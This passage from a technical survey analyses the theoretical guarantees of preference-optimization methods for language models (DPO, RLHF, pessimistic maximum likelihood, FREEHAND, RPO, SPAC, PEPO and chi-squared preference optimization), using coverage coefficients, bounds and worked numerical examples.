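By the curvature of the loss, an excess loss of η implies a mean squared error in z of at most 2η/c. Coverage then gives a bound on the error under π_target. The last step bounds the change in the normalizing constant, which produces the factor e^M. The first-order terms cancel when their signs are kept, so the third term alone is enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, the two policies' expected rewards differ by at most √(KL/2).

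In the density-ratio case, the theorem's assumptions imply all-policy coverage, even though it explicitly requires coverage of only one policy. It is therefore not as large an improvement on Theorem 4.1 as it seems. The limit on log-probabilities means that π_target gives every response a probability of at least e^(−M/4). If π_target is also at most C times as likely as the data source to give any response, then no policy can have a density ratio above C·e^(M/4). The numbers are also impractical, since with 50,000 possible tokens at each of ten steps, M must be at least 433 and e^M at least about 10^188. The theorem is more useful for showing how the choice of loss matters.

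### Why the logistic loss flattens

Curvature is the second derivative of the loss. The first derivative of DPO's logistic loss is −βσ(−βz), and differentiating again gives

ℓ″(z) = β²σ(βz)σ(−βz).

For large gaps, one of the two factors is close to 1 and the other shrinks like e^(−β|z|), so the curvature does too. The second derivative of (z − τ)² is 2 everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues use ½ in their discussion, which is still a valid lower bound. The table sets β = 1 and τ = 1/2.

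| True reward gap | Win rate | Target z, logistic | Target z, squared | Curvature, logistic | Curvature, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5 | 0.49 | 0.0066 | 2 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10 | 0.50 | 0.000045 | 2 |

With an excess loss of 0.001, the typical error in z under the logistic loss is about 0.09 near a gap of 0 and 0.55 near a gap of 5. Under the squared loss, it is about 0.03 at any gap. DPO also has no term that stops z from growing during training, so the curvature of its loss can keep falling, as it did in the reported experiments.

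The theorem measures each method's distance from its own target, so the better curvature doesn't prove that the squared loss gives better policies. The squared loss also conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the target for each neighboring pair is 0.23. Meeting both targets would make the log-ratio between the first and third responses 0.46, but the target for that pair is 0.38. No policy meets all three targets, so the theorem's realizability assumption fails. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic.

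### Learning a reward first or fitting the policy directly

RLHF without a correction for uncertainty also trusts a fitted reward, which raises the question of whether the separate reward model helps. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches in a linear setting. The reward is linear in d_R known features, and policy log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. The analysis also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy features can express every reward in the class, π_ref belongs to the policy class, and both methods solve their optimization problems exactly.

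Their measure is the shortfall in expected reward from the best unregularized policy. Leaving out logarithms and small correction terms, the bounds are

- RLHF: D + Λ_R·√(d_R/n)
- DPO: D + Λ_P·d_P/(βn), once n is large enough.

D is the suboptimality due to regularization, at most β times the KL divergence of the best policy from π_ref. Λ_R and Λ_P measure coverage. Each is roughly one over the square root of the data's variance in the least-covered feature direction, so the data must again cover all directions, not only those π* uses.

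If the dimensions and coverage terms are equal and D is ignored, DPO has the smaller bound when n exceeds d/β², which is 100,000 pairs for d = 1,000 and β = 0.1. With coverage terms of 1, the statistical parts of the bounds are 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO at 10,000 pairs, and 0.03 and 0.01 at a million pairs. Nika and colleagues also say that RLHF does better when n < d, as is usual for language models. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both expressions exceed 1 when n < d, so both bounds hold trivially.

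DPO's advantage with large data sets depends on ignoring D, which does not shrink as the data set grows if β stays fixed. Lowering β reduces D but increases the other term. The best compromise is β proportional to √(d_P/n), which gives DPO a rate of √(d_P/n), while RLHF can set β to zero and keep √(d_R/n). RLHF then has the better rate if d_R is smaller than d_P, meaning the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. The authors expect this to be common in multi-step problems, where a simple reward can still require a complicated policy. Part of the gap in rates may come from the analysis, because the DPO proof uses the smoothness of the regularized problem and the RLHF proof does not.

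RLHF can outperform DPO when the reward is simple, even if the two feature dimensions are equal. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, because its training can distort the sparse structure of the reward. A reward learner restricted to k nonzero weights achieves an error of order k·log(d)/n, which is about 100 times smaller when d = 10,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants. Searching over all sets of k features takes a lot of computation, and the usual faster method, which penalizes the total size of the weights, only guarantees an error of order √(k·log(d)/n). For the same d and k, that bound is smaller than DPO's lower bound only up to about a million pairs.

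## Guarantees from explicit pessimism

Pessimism removes the need for all-policy coverage by choosing the policy with the best worst case. The worst case has a simple formula when rewards are linear, but nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, so several methods try to approximate it.

### A confidence ellipsoid for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for preference data. They assume that r*(x, a) = θ*·φ(x, a), where φ is a known list of d features. For simplicity, let φ have length at most 1 and θ* length at most B. The learner fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood. If z_i is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair i, the matrix

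Σ = (1/n)·∑ z_i z_iᵀ

records which directions the data have explored. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂:

(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ* − θ̂) ≤ f², with f = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

Here C is a universal constant and 1/γ = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B). (A small multiple of the identity matrix, omitted here, handles directions the data don't cover.) In the proof, the slope of the log-likelihood at θ* comes only from label noise and has size about √(d/n), while the curvature is at least γ in the directions that Σ measures, so the maximum can't be far from θ*. The ellipsoid is longer in directions where fewer comparisons differ.

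Now let φ_π be the average feature vector of policy π, and let v be a fixed baseline vector. The lowest value of π relative to the baseline, over all weights in the ellipsoid, is

L(π) = (φ_π − v)·θ̂ − f·√((φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v)).

The first term is the fitted value, and the second penalizes poor coverage. The algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, returns the policy that maximizes L.

The penalty can reverse a choice between two responses. Suppose annotators preferred response A to a standard reply in 620 of 1,000 comparisons, and response B to the same reply in 7 of 10. Each response has its own feature, the standard reply is the baseline, and f = 0.15.

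| Response | Comparisons | Fitted lead over the standard reply | Penalty | Worst-case lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| B | 10 | 0.85 | 1.51 | −0.66 |

Maximum likelihood picks B and the pessimistic rule picks A. If B kept winning 70% of its comparisons, the pessimistic rule would switch to B after about 90 of them.

The baseline is needed because labels only give information about differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so without a baseline the penalty can be arbitrarily large, even though both responses share that feature. Subtracting (1, 0) from both removes the problem. The subtraction doesn't affect which policy has the highest fitted reward, but it can change which policy is chosen once the penalty is included, although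 Zhu and colleagues write that it doesn't. If annotators had compared only A and B with each other, and B had won 6 times out of 10, its fitted lead of 0.41 would be well below the penalty of 1.5. The rule would then choose whichever of the two was the baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

### What the penalty buys and what it costs

If θ* lies in the ellipsoid, L never overstates a policy's value relative to the baseline. The short argument for pessimism given earlier then limits the shortfall of π̂ to the gap between the true value of π* and its worst case:

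J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f·√((φ_π* − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π* − v)).

The factor of 2 appears because θ* and the worst-case weights can lie on opposite sides of θ̂. The bound involves only the features of π*, averaged over prompts, so errors that cancel between prompts do no harm. For fixed B, the bound shrinks like √(d/n), and Zhu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The bound grows steeply with B, because 1/γ rises from 9.5 at B = 1 to about 22,000 at B = 5.

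They also construct a problem on which maximum likelihood fails however large n is. Two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1, and there are four possible responses:

- features (0, 0), reward 0
- features (0, 1), reward 0.1, the best
- features (1, 0), reward −1
- features (1, 1), reward −0.9.

All but one of the n comparisons are between the last two responses, and they measure the second weight accurately. The remaining comparison, between the responses with rewards 0 and −1, is the only evidence about the first weight. The worse response wins it 27% of the time. When that happens, the fit pushes the first weight as high as the limit on θ allows, to about 1.36 when B = 2, and the learner picks a response that is worse than the best by at least 1. More comparisons of the other kind don't help, so the expected loss stays near 0.27. (The published theorem states a bound of 0.1, which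 its proof establishes for n above 500.)

The pessimistic rule avoids this loss with high probability. A bad response's worst-case value can't exceed its true reward, which is negative, while the response with features (0, 0) has a value of 0. The rule therefore chooses between the two good responses, and it picks the better one once the second weight is known precisely enough.

Pessimism can favor a worse response when the best one is rare, as in the running example. If the baseline is the average reward under π_ref and the penalty is two standard errors, then at 1,000 pairs the third response is 0.35 above the baseline but has a penalty of 0.91. Even if all the fitted rewards were exactly right, the rule would prefer the first response until there were about 17,000 pairs.

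The ellipsoid requires fixed features. Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to nonlinear rewards, but their extension has an error term that does not shrink as n grows. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use the same ellipsoid for a problem in which two groups of annotators label every pair. They warn that it does not automatically apply to a reward network whose layers are all trained together. Training only a linear last layer on a frozen network fixes the features but doesn't ensure that the true reward is linear in them.

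### A confidence set for any reward class

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a linear model by defining the confidence set through the likelihood itself. Let ℓ(r) be the log-likelihood of all the labels under reward r, and let r̂ maximize it. The set contains every reward that fits almost as well:

𝓡_D = {r ∈ 𝓡 : ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ(r̂) − ζ}, where ζ is a constant times log(|𝓡|/δ).

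Response B has 7 wins out of 10, so a tolerance of ζ = 2 keeps every lead between −0.46 and 2.42 in the set. A's lowest remaining lead is 0.36, so the worst case still favors A. Defining the set does not require a matrix Σ or symmetry around the estimate.

Their algorithm, called FREEHAND, then returns

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r ∈ 𝓡_D of {E_π[r] − E_μ[r]},

where μ is a baseline distribution over responses and plays the same role as v. To measure coverage, draw a from the comparison policy π* and b from μ, and let e_r be the difference between the true and candidate reward gaps, Δr* − Δr. The coefficient C_𝓡 is the largest value, over all r in 𝓡, of the average of e_r divided by its root mean square on the data, or zero if that is larger. When the class contains r*, rewards lie between 0 and R_max and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with probability at least 1 − δ

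J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c·C_𝓡·κ·√(log(|𝓡|/δ)/n).

The constant c is universal, and κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over possible reward gaps. Raising R_max from 1 to 5 raises κ from 5 to 150, which multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 875.

The proof first shows that r* lies in 𝓡_D with high probability, and then that every reward in the set gives nearly the right win rates on the data. Converting win rates back into rewards introduces the factor κ. The worst-case reward for π* is also in the set, so its average error under π* is at most C_𝓡 times its error on the data.

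If μ generates one response in each pair, the change-of-measure inequality gives C_𝓡 ≤ √C^π*, and a restricted reward class can make C_𝓡 much smaller. For linear rewards, the theorem recovers the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. If π* is μ itself, C_𝓡 is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as μ, even when there is too little data to learn anything else.

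Zhan and colleagues also show that in problems with H steps, data can cover each step well, with a coefficient of C, while the coefficient for whole sequences is C^H. When labels compare whole sequences, coverage of single steps isn't enough, and on some problems no algorithm's loss shrinks with more pairs. In text generation, as noted earlier, the two kinds of coverage coincide.

The theorem assumes that the learner can solve the max-min problem, which Zhan and colleagues describe as computationally hard in general. For a language model, the inner step would search all reward networks that fit the labels almost optimally for the one that makes the current policy look worst. Estimating how bad the policy looks requires sampling responses from it, and the network that makes it look worst can change whenever the policy changes. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty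 on the likelihood and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward. With neural networks, these steps are not guaranteed to reach the theorem's solution.

### From the worst case to a supervised term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a similar penalized problem and reduce it to a single loss. Write ℒ(r) for the average negative log-likelihood of the labels and π_base for the baseline policy. They seek

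max over π of min over r of {η·(E_π[r] − E_π_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + ℒ(r)}.

The adversary may choose any reward in the class, but it incurs a penalty for fitting the labels poorly. When η is small, this penalty is large relative to what the adversary gains by lowering the policy's value.

The derivation begins by exchanging the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. For a fixed r, the best response is the closed-form policy π_r from the derivation of DPO, and the value it attains is the average of β log Z_r, where Z_r is its normalizing constant. This leaves

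min over r of {η·E_{a∼π_base}[β log Z_r(x) − r(x, a)] + ℒ(r)}.

By DPO's change of variables, the expression in square brackets equals −β log(π_r/π_ref), and its π_ref part does not depend on r. Writing everything in terms of the policy gives

min over π of {ηβ·E_{a∼π_base}[−log π(a|x)] + DPO loss}.

The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from π_base. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO) and use the distribution of preferred responses as π_base. The data always cover this choice, because no response is more than twice as common among the preferred responses as among all the responses in the data.

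The supervised term settles which policy to pick when the DPO loss leaves the question open. In the earlier example with π_ref = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), β = 1 and no labels on the third response, DPO could end at (0.06, 0.04, 0.90), with J_β = −1.12. With any positive weight on the supervised term, the only minimizer is (0.6, 0.4, 0), with J_β = 0.00. The best possible policy has J_β = 0.18 and keeps some probability on the third response. RPO removes that response because it has no labels, whatever its quality. (A lower limit on the reward would let it keep a little.)

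At β = 1, both terms happen to favor making the first response 1.5 times as likely as the second. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss favors a ratio of about 58, while the supervised term still favors 1.5. The weight on the supervised term therefore matters. The theory sets β = 1/√n and η proportional to 1/√n, so this weight, ηβ, shrinks like 1/n. At n = 10,000 pairs, β is 0.01.

With these settings, the policy that solves the original max-min problem satisfies

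J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [√6·(1 + e^R_max)²·(C_𝓡² + 1)·ι + 4·KL(π*‖π_ref)]/(4√n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ι² is the logarithm of the size of the reward class divided by δ. The coefficient is the same as in the theorem for FREEHAND, but here it appears squared. Suppose a candidate reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the data. It can lower the apparent value of π* by at most C_𝓡·ε, and its worse fit costs the adversary an amount proportional to ε²/η. The difference between the two is largest at some middle value of ε, where it is proportional to η·C_𝓡².

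A learner that knew C_𝓡 could choose η to suit it and get a bound linear in the coefficient. Without that knowledge, matching the policy that always gives the third response in the running example takes about 1,100 times as many pairs as matching the one that always gives the first. This calculation takes π_ref as the baseline, uses the bound C_𝓡² ≤ C^π*, and ignores the KL term. With the linear bound, the factor would be 50.

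Two other papers from May 2024 use related methods. Cen and colleagues start with the reward and, among rewards that fit the labels, prefer those whose best achievable value is low. This is the exchanged form of the problem above, and it also leads to DPO plus an imitation term. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the bound from Cen and colleagues still contains an all-policy coefficient. Fisch and colleagues guard against a family of reward models, but they train those models first and then fit the policy's implicit reward to them, which loses DPO's advantage of a single training stage.

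### Why the derivation needs a convex class

Exchanging the maximum and the minimum is valid only under a condition on the reward class. Liu and colleagues assume that the class is compact and "convex-like". A class is convex-like if, for example, it contains the average of any two of its rewards. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy this. Huang and colleagues object that without convexity, DPO plus a supervised term loses its single-policy guarantee.

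A small example shows how this can happen. The reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.99998, 0.00001 and 0.00001, and the reward class contains two candidates, (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1), one of which is true. There is a 67% chance that neither rare response appears in a data set of 10,000 pairs, in which case the labels give no evidence about which candidate is true. The data cover the first response almost perfectly, so a single-policy guarantee should ensure a reward close to 0.6.

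Solving the max-min problem does ensure this. The first response is worth 0.6 under both candidates, while any mixture of the other two responses is worth at most 0.5 under one of the candidates. RPO, however, can return only a policy that is optimal for one of the two candidates. With β = 0.01, the theory's value for 10,000 pairs, each of those policies puts nearly all its probability on one of the rare responses. Both policies have the same RPO loss, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them, and the wrong one receives almost no reward.

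If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), the problem would disappear. The optimal policy for that reward nearly always gives the first response, and its supervised loss is close to 0, compared with about 28 for the optimal policies of the original two rewards. For language models, averaging two rewards amounts to taking the normalized geometric mean of two policies, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent that mean.

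The objection applies to the simplified loss that developers would use. The bound for the original max-min problem does not require convexity, but that problem is about as hard to solve as the one in FREEHAND.

### SPAC: a game between policy and critic

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, keep the max-min order and solve the problem by repeated play. Their method, SPAC, alternates between a policy and a reward function called the critic. In round t, the critic f_t is the reward that minimizes

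(average of f on responses from π_t) − (average of f on reference responses) + λ·(negative log-likelihood of f).

The policy then moves towards responses with high critic scores, with π_{t+1} proportional to π_t·exp(f_t/η). After T rounds, the algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies it has produced.

The critic only has to be pessimistic about the current policy's average reward. A separate lower bound for every response would be much harder to compute for a general reward class. Ji and colleagues prove that the mixture approaches the optimal policy when the data cover that policy.

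In the three-response example, this process finds the safe answer without a convex class. The policy starts from equal probabilities, with η = 1. If it favours the second or third response, the critic chooses the reward under which that response is worthless. Over two rounds, the first response gains 1.2 in its exponent and each of the others gains 1.0. After 40 rounds, the policy gives the first response 96% of the time.

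Storing a separate critic and reweighting a language model's distribution exactly are both impractical, so SPAC uses DPO's substitution. The policy update implies that f_t equals η log(π_{t+1}/π_t) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the critic's loss gives a single loss for the next policy. It combines a DPO loss, with π_t in place of π_ref, and a term that lowers the probability of responses sampled from π_t and raises that of reference responses, which can come from the data. Each round therefore needs newly generated responses but no new labels.

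The substitution changes the realizability assumption. DPO only needs its policy class to contain the maximizer of J_β. In SPAC, the critics available in round t are the rewards that some policy in the class can express relative to π_t. For these to include r*, the class must contain the policy proportional to π_t·exp(r*/η) for every π_t that the algorithm reaches. This assumption is unusual because it depends on the algorithm's path. It holds for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalization, if r* is linear in the same features and the weights are unbounded. A neural network that can represent π_t is not guaranteed to be able to represent the reweighted policy.

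### PEPO: agreement among separately trained policies

All the methods described so far obtain pessimism by searching for a bad reward. PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization) obtains it from disagreement between models trained on different data. The method was introduced in the 2026 paper that commented on the bound by Cen and colleagues, and it has three steps.

1. Split the preference pairs into K separate subsets of equal size.
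2. Train one policy π_k on each subset with a modified DPO loss, log σ(βΔ + λ) in place of log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the usual difference in log(π/π_ref) between the preferred and rejected responses.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to the smallest value of π_k(a|x)·exp(−ζ_k(x)) over the K policies.

The shift λ reduces each policy's implicit reward gap for a given win rate. If a response has won w of m comparisons in a subset, λ is the log-odds of w/m minus the log-odds of w/(m + 2), which would be the win rate if the response had lost two more comparisons. The shift is 0.51 for 7 wins out of 10 and 0.005 for 620 out of 1,000. The term ζ_k(x) is the average of log(π_k/π_ref) on responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. Because each of the K implicit rewards is known only up to a constant, ζ_k(x) is used to put them on a common scale.

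Suppose three policies give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), (0.6, 0.05, 0.35) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and all the ζ_k are zero. The smallest probabilities for each response are 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05, which sum to 0.7. Dividing by this sum gives about (0.86, 0.07, 0.07), so the response on which the policies agree gains probability.

For text, nobody can compute the sum over all responses, but sampling doesn't require it. The system draws a response from one member of the ensemble and accepts it with probability equal to the smallest score any member gives it, divided by the score from the member that produced it. In the example, it accepts 70% of draws. It accepts fewer when the members' scores differ more, and longer responses leave more room for them to differ. The paper also gives a faster version that combines the policies token by token, but this only approximates the distribution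 in the theorem.

The theorem covers the tabular case, in which there are finitely many prompts and responses and the policy can set every probability freely. Let X be the number of prompts and A the number of responses. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and repeated comparisons are spread evenly over the subsets. If K is 3.5·log(XA²/δ), rounded up, then with probability at least 1 − δ

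J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ √(C^π*·M/n), where M is of order e^R_max·X·A², up to logarithms and powers of R_max.

The coefficient C^π* compares π* with the policy that generated the data, which can be any policy. A second version of the bound shrinks as 1/n, but it depends on the maximum density ratio and has a factor of 1/β.

The formula for K corresponds to each ensemble member having about a one-in-four chance of underestimating any given reward gap. With enough independent members, at least one almost certainly does, so the minimum of their estimates is a lower bound and only the coverage of π* enters the final result. But a larger K leaves less data for each member, and the bound on the estimation error grows with K², so the best K is the smallest one that still ensures pessimism.

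With one prompt, three responses and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires 19 members. For ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would require 768, and the factor A² would be about 10^94. The language-model experiments use only two or three members, each a small set of added weights on a shared frozen model. Preference data also rarely contain the same pair twice. With a single label, the observed win rate is 0 or 1 and the formula for λ has no finite value, so the implementation makes λ a tunable setting.

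Unlike the other methods, PEPO never uses the probabilities that the data source assigned to its responses. This matters because developers often train on text written by other companies' models, whose probabilities they cannot see. Chi-squared preference optimization needs the data to come from π_ref, and the PEPO paper argues that DPO plus a supervised term has a similar weakness, because it needs a baseline policy that the data cover. That requirement looks easier to meet than the paper suggests, because the supervised term needs only samples from the baseline, and the preferred responses in the data set are such samples, whichever model wrote them. In the bound for RPO's max-min problem, π_ref appears only through KL(π*‖π_ref). The more serious restriction on RPO is its convexity assumption, and the main restriction on PEPO is the tabular setting. The PEPO paper leaves open whether a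 DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data source is unknown.

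## Chi-squared regularization

The methods in the previous section get their pessimism from an adversary, an ensemble or an added supervised term. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), introduced by Huang and colleagues, gets it by changing the penalty for moving away from π_ref. It trains a single policy on a single loss that differs from DPO's in one line.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

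A penalty produces pessimism if it is at least as large as the possible error in a policy's estimated value. By the change-of-measure inequality, that error is at most √(C^π)·ε_stat, and C^π equals 1 + 2D_χ²(π‖π_ref). The chi-squared divergence therefore grows whenever the possible error does, while KL can stay small even as the error becomes large.

In an earlier example, π_ref gave the third response a probability of 10^−6, and the policy (0.543, 0.362, 0.095) had a KL of 1.02 but a C^π of about 9,000. With ε_stat = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this policy's estimated value could be wrong by as much as 0.95. The KL penalty subtracts 0.10 from that estimate, while a chi-squared penalty would subtract about 450.

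Raising β can solve the problem, but it makes the policy less sensitive to reward differences. Suppose a policy moves a share q of its probability to a response that π_ref gives with a small probability p. Then √C^π is about q/√p, while KL is about q·log(q/p). A response missing from n pairs can have p around 1/n. Because ε_stat shrinks like 1/√n, the possible error stays at about q however large n is. The KL penalty is about βq·log n, so it offsets the error only if β is at least of order 1/log n, and squaring the number of pairs only halves the required β. With β that large, the policy barely responds to reward differences much smaller than β.

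KL regularization also allows very large density ratios. The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective can't give every response a higher probability than π_ref does, so at least one response has a ratio π/π_ref of at most 1. Any other response has a reward at most R_max higher, which raises log(π/π_ref) by at most R_max/β. The ratio is therefore at most exp(R_max/β), and a response that has the highest reward but is rare under π_ref can come close to this limit. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000.

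### From the penalty to a training loss

KL and the chi-squared divergence are both averages of some function f(π/π_ref) under π_ref. The function is z log z for KL and ½(z − 1)² for chi-squared. Suppose a policy maximizes expected reward minus β times such a divergence and gives every response positive probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

r(x, a) = β·f′(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + Z(x),

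where Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. For KL, f′(z) = log z + 1, which is DPO's implicit reward up to a constant.

The chi-squared divergence alone has f′(z) = z − 1, but its optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and then the formula fails. In the running example, π_ref gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to responses with rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0. With β = 0.1, the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty is (0.96, 0, 0.04), and it would be the same if the second response had a reward of 0.2 or 0. Because the policy no longer determines the reward, DPO cannot substitute policies for rewards.

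Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL term and add the chi-squared term to it. Their policy maximizes

E_π[r] − β·D_χ²(π‖π_ref) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Adding the two derivatives gives (z − 1) + (log z + 1) = z + log z, which they call the link function φ(z). As z approaches zero, log z falls without limit, so no response with a finite reward can have zero probability. Substituting βφ(π/π_ref) for the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the χPO loss on a pair:

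−log σ(clip[βφ(π(a₊|x)/π_ref(a₊|x)) − βφ(π(a₋|x)/π_ref(a₋|x))]).

DPO uses log z instead of φ(z) and does not clip. Clipping keeps the predicted reward gap between −2R_max and 2R_max. True gaps never exceed R_max in magnitude, so clipping leaves correct predictions unchanged and stops extreme density ratios from inflating the statistical error.

The mixed penalty has a much lower limit on density ratios. Again, some response has a ratio of at most 1, so φ is at most 1 there and at most 1 + R_max/β everywhere else. Since φ(z) is at least z when z ≥ 1, no ratio exceeds 1 + R_max/β. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11. The table gives the density ratio for each value of the scaled reward (r − Z)/β under the links log z and φ(z).

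| (r − Z)/β | Ratio with log z (DPO) | Ratio with φ(z) (χPO) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 490 million | 17.2 |

The two links are almost identical for low rewards, but for high rewards the ratio grows exponentially under KL and roughly in proportion to the reward under the mixed penalty.

This caution lowers the expected reward when the rewards are correct. In the running example with β = 0.1, the mixed penalty gives the policy (0.82, 0.15, 0.03), with an expected reward of 0.76, while KL gives (0.84, 0.04, 0.12), with an expected reward of 0.81. But χPO can safely use a smaller β. At β = 0.01, its policy has an expected reward of 0.84, and the largest density ratio is still only 19.

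The KL term can have any positive weight up to that of the chi-squared term. With φ(z) = z + γ log z and γ between 0 and 1, the guarantee changes only by a constant factor, so in the theory the KL term only keeps probabilities positive. But a tiny γ causes other problems. With γ = 0.01 in the running example, the second response would need a probability of about 10^−47 to represent its reward correctly. Huang and colleagues warn that γ can affect whether a policy class meets the theorem's assumptions.

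Huang and colleagues also found that density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so in their language-model experiments they replaced z with z^α in the link, with α as low as 1/4. χPO held up better than DPO under long training in these experiments. However, using z^α weakens the protection, because the limit on the ratio becomes (1 + R_max/β)^(1/α) by the same argument as before. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit rises from 21 to about 190,000 when α = 1/4, compared with 490 million under KL. They say that a guarantee based on single-policy coverage still holds, at a slower rate.

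### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that both responses in each pair come from π_ref. It also makes two assumptions about the policy class Π:

- Π contains the policy that maximizes expected true reward minus the mixed penalty.
- For every policy in Π, the implicit rewards βφ(π/π_ref) of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V_max, where V_max ≥ R_max.

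Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the χPO policy π̂ satisfies the following bound for every comparison policy π* at once, up to a constant factor:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max·e^(2R_max)·√(C^π*·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β·C^π* + V_max²·e^(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

If β suits the comparison policy, the other two terms are no larger than the first, which leaves

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max·e^(2R_max)·√(C^π*·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

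The bound is on expected reward, without any penalty, and the only coverage coefficient in it is that of π*. For fixed R_max, V_max and Π, the number of pairs needed to come within ε of π* is proportional to C^π*/ε². The comparison policy π* can be π_ref itself, whose coefficient is 1, so with enough data χPO cannot do much worse than π_ref. Unlike the guarantee for DPO plus a supervised term, this one does not require the policy class to be convex.

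### How the proof works

The proof concerns the learned policy's implicit reward, r̂ = βφ(π̂/π_ref). Clipping multiplies the reward errors by a factor of 2V_max/R_max, which the formulas below omit.

χPO is a maximum-likelihood fit over the implicit rewards of the policies in Π. By the realizability assumption, these include the true reward up to a constant per prompt. The standard analysis then gives an error ε_stat² of order R_max²·e^(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/n on pairs from π_ref. The change-of-measure inequality extends this to responses from other policies.

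The next step is to show that π̂ is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward r̂ under the mixed penalty. The derivative of the penalized objective with respect to a response's probability is r̂ − βφ(π/π_ref), up to a constant per prompt. By the definition of r̂, this is zero for every response at π = π̂. The objective is concave, so π̂ maximizes it over all policies, including those outside Π, without a separate optimization step. The DPO proof used the same fact with the KL penalty, so the two methods differ in which errors their penalties can cancel.

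Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* under r̂, subtracting the value of π_ref from both sides gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^π*)·ε_stat + β[D_χ²(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π*‖π_ref)] + √(C^π̂)·ε_stat − β·D_χ²(π̂‖π_ref).

The third term is the one that forces DPO to assume all-policy coverage. Here the fourth term cancels it. The divergence in that term equals (C^π̂ − 1)/2, so the penalty grows in proportion to C^π̂, while the error grows only with its square root. Apart from a leftover β/2, their difference is

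√(C^π̂)·ε_stat − β·C^π̂/2 ≤ ε_stat²/(2β).

With ε_stat = β = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.005, regardless of the learned policy's coefficient C^π̂. A KL penalty could not achieve this, because the KL divergence can be close to 1 even when C^π̂ is in the thousands.

KL is at most 2D_χ², so the penalty on π* is at most 1.5β(C^π* − 1), and the whole bound becomes

√(C^π*)·ε_stat + 1.5β·C^π* + ε_stat²/(2β).

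(The published proof bounds KL by D_χ² instead of 2D_χ². That bound fails for a policy that always gives one of two responses equally likely under π_ref, where KL is 0.69 and D_χ² is 0.5, but correcting the error changes only constants.) The middle term is the bias from keeping the policy too close to π_ref, and the last term is the error from overoptimization. Setting β = ε_stat/√(C^π*) makes all three terms proportional to √(C^π*)·ε_stat.

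### An example with two unseen responses

Huang and colleagues compare the methods on a prompt with four responses. The learner considers only two reward functions, which give the common responses the same rewards but differ on which of two rare responses is good. The table shows what happens with n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n ≈ 0.032 when the learner picks the wrong reward function.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
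|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 99.2% |
| Rare, good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
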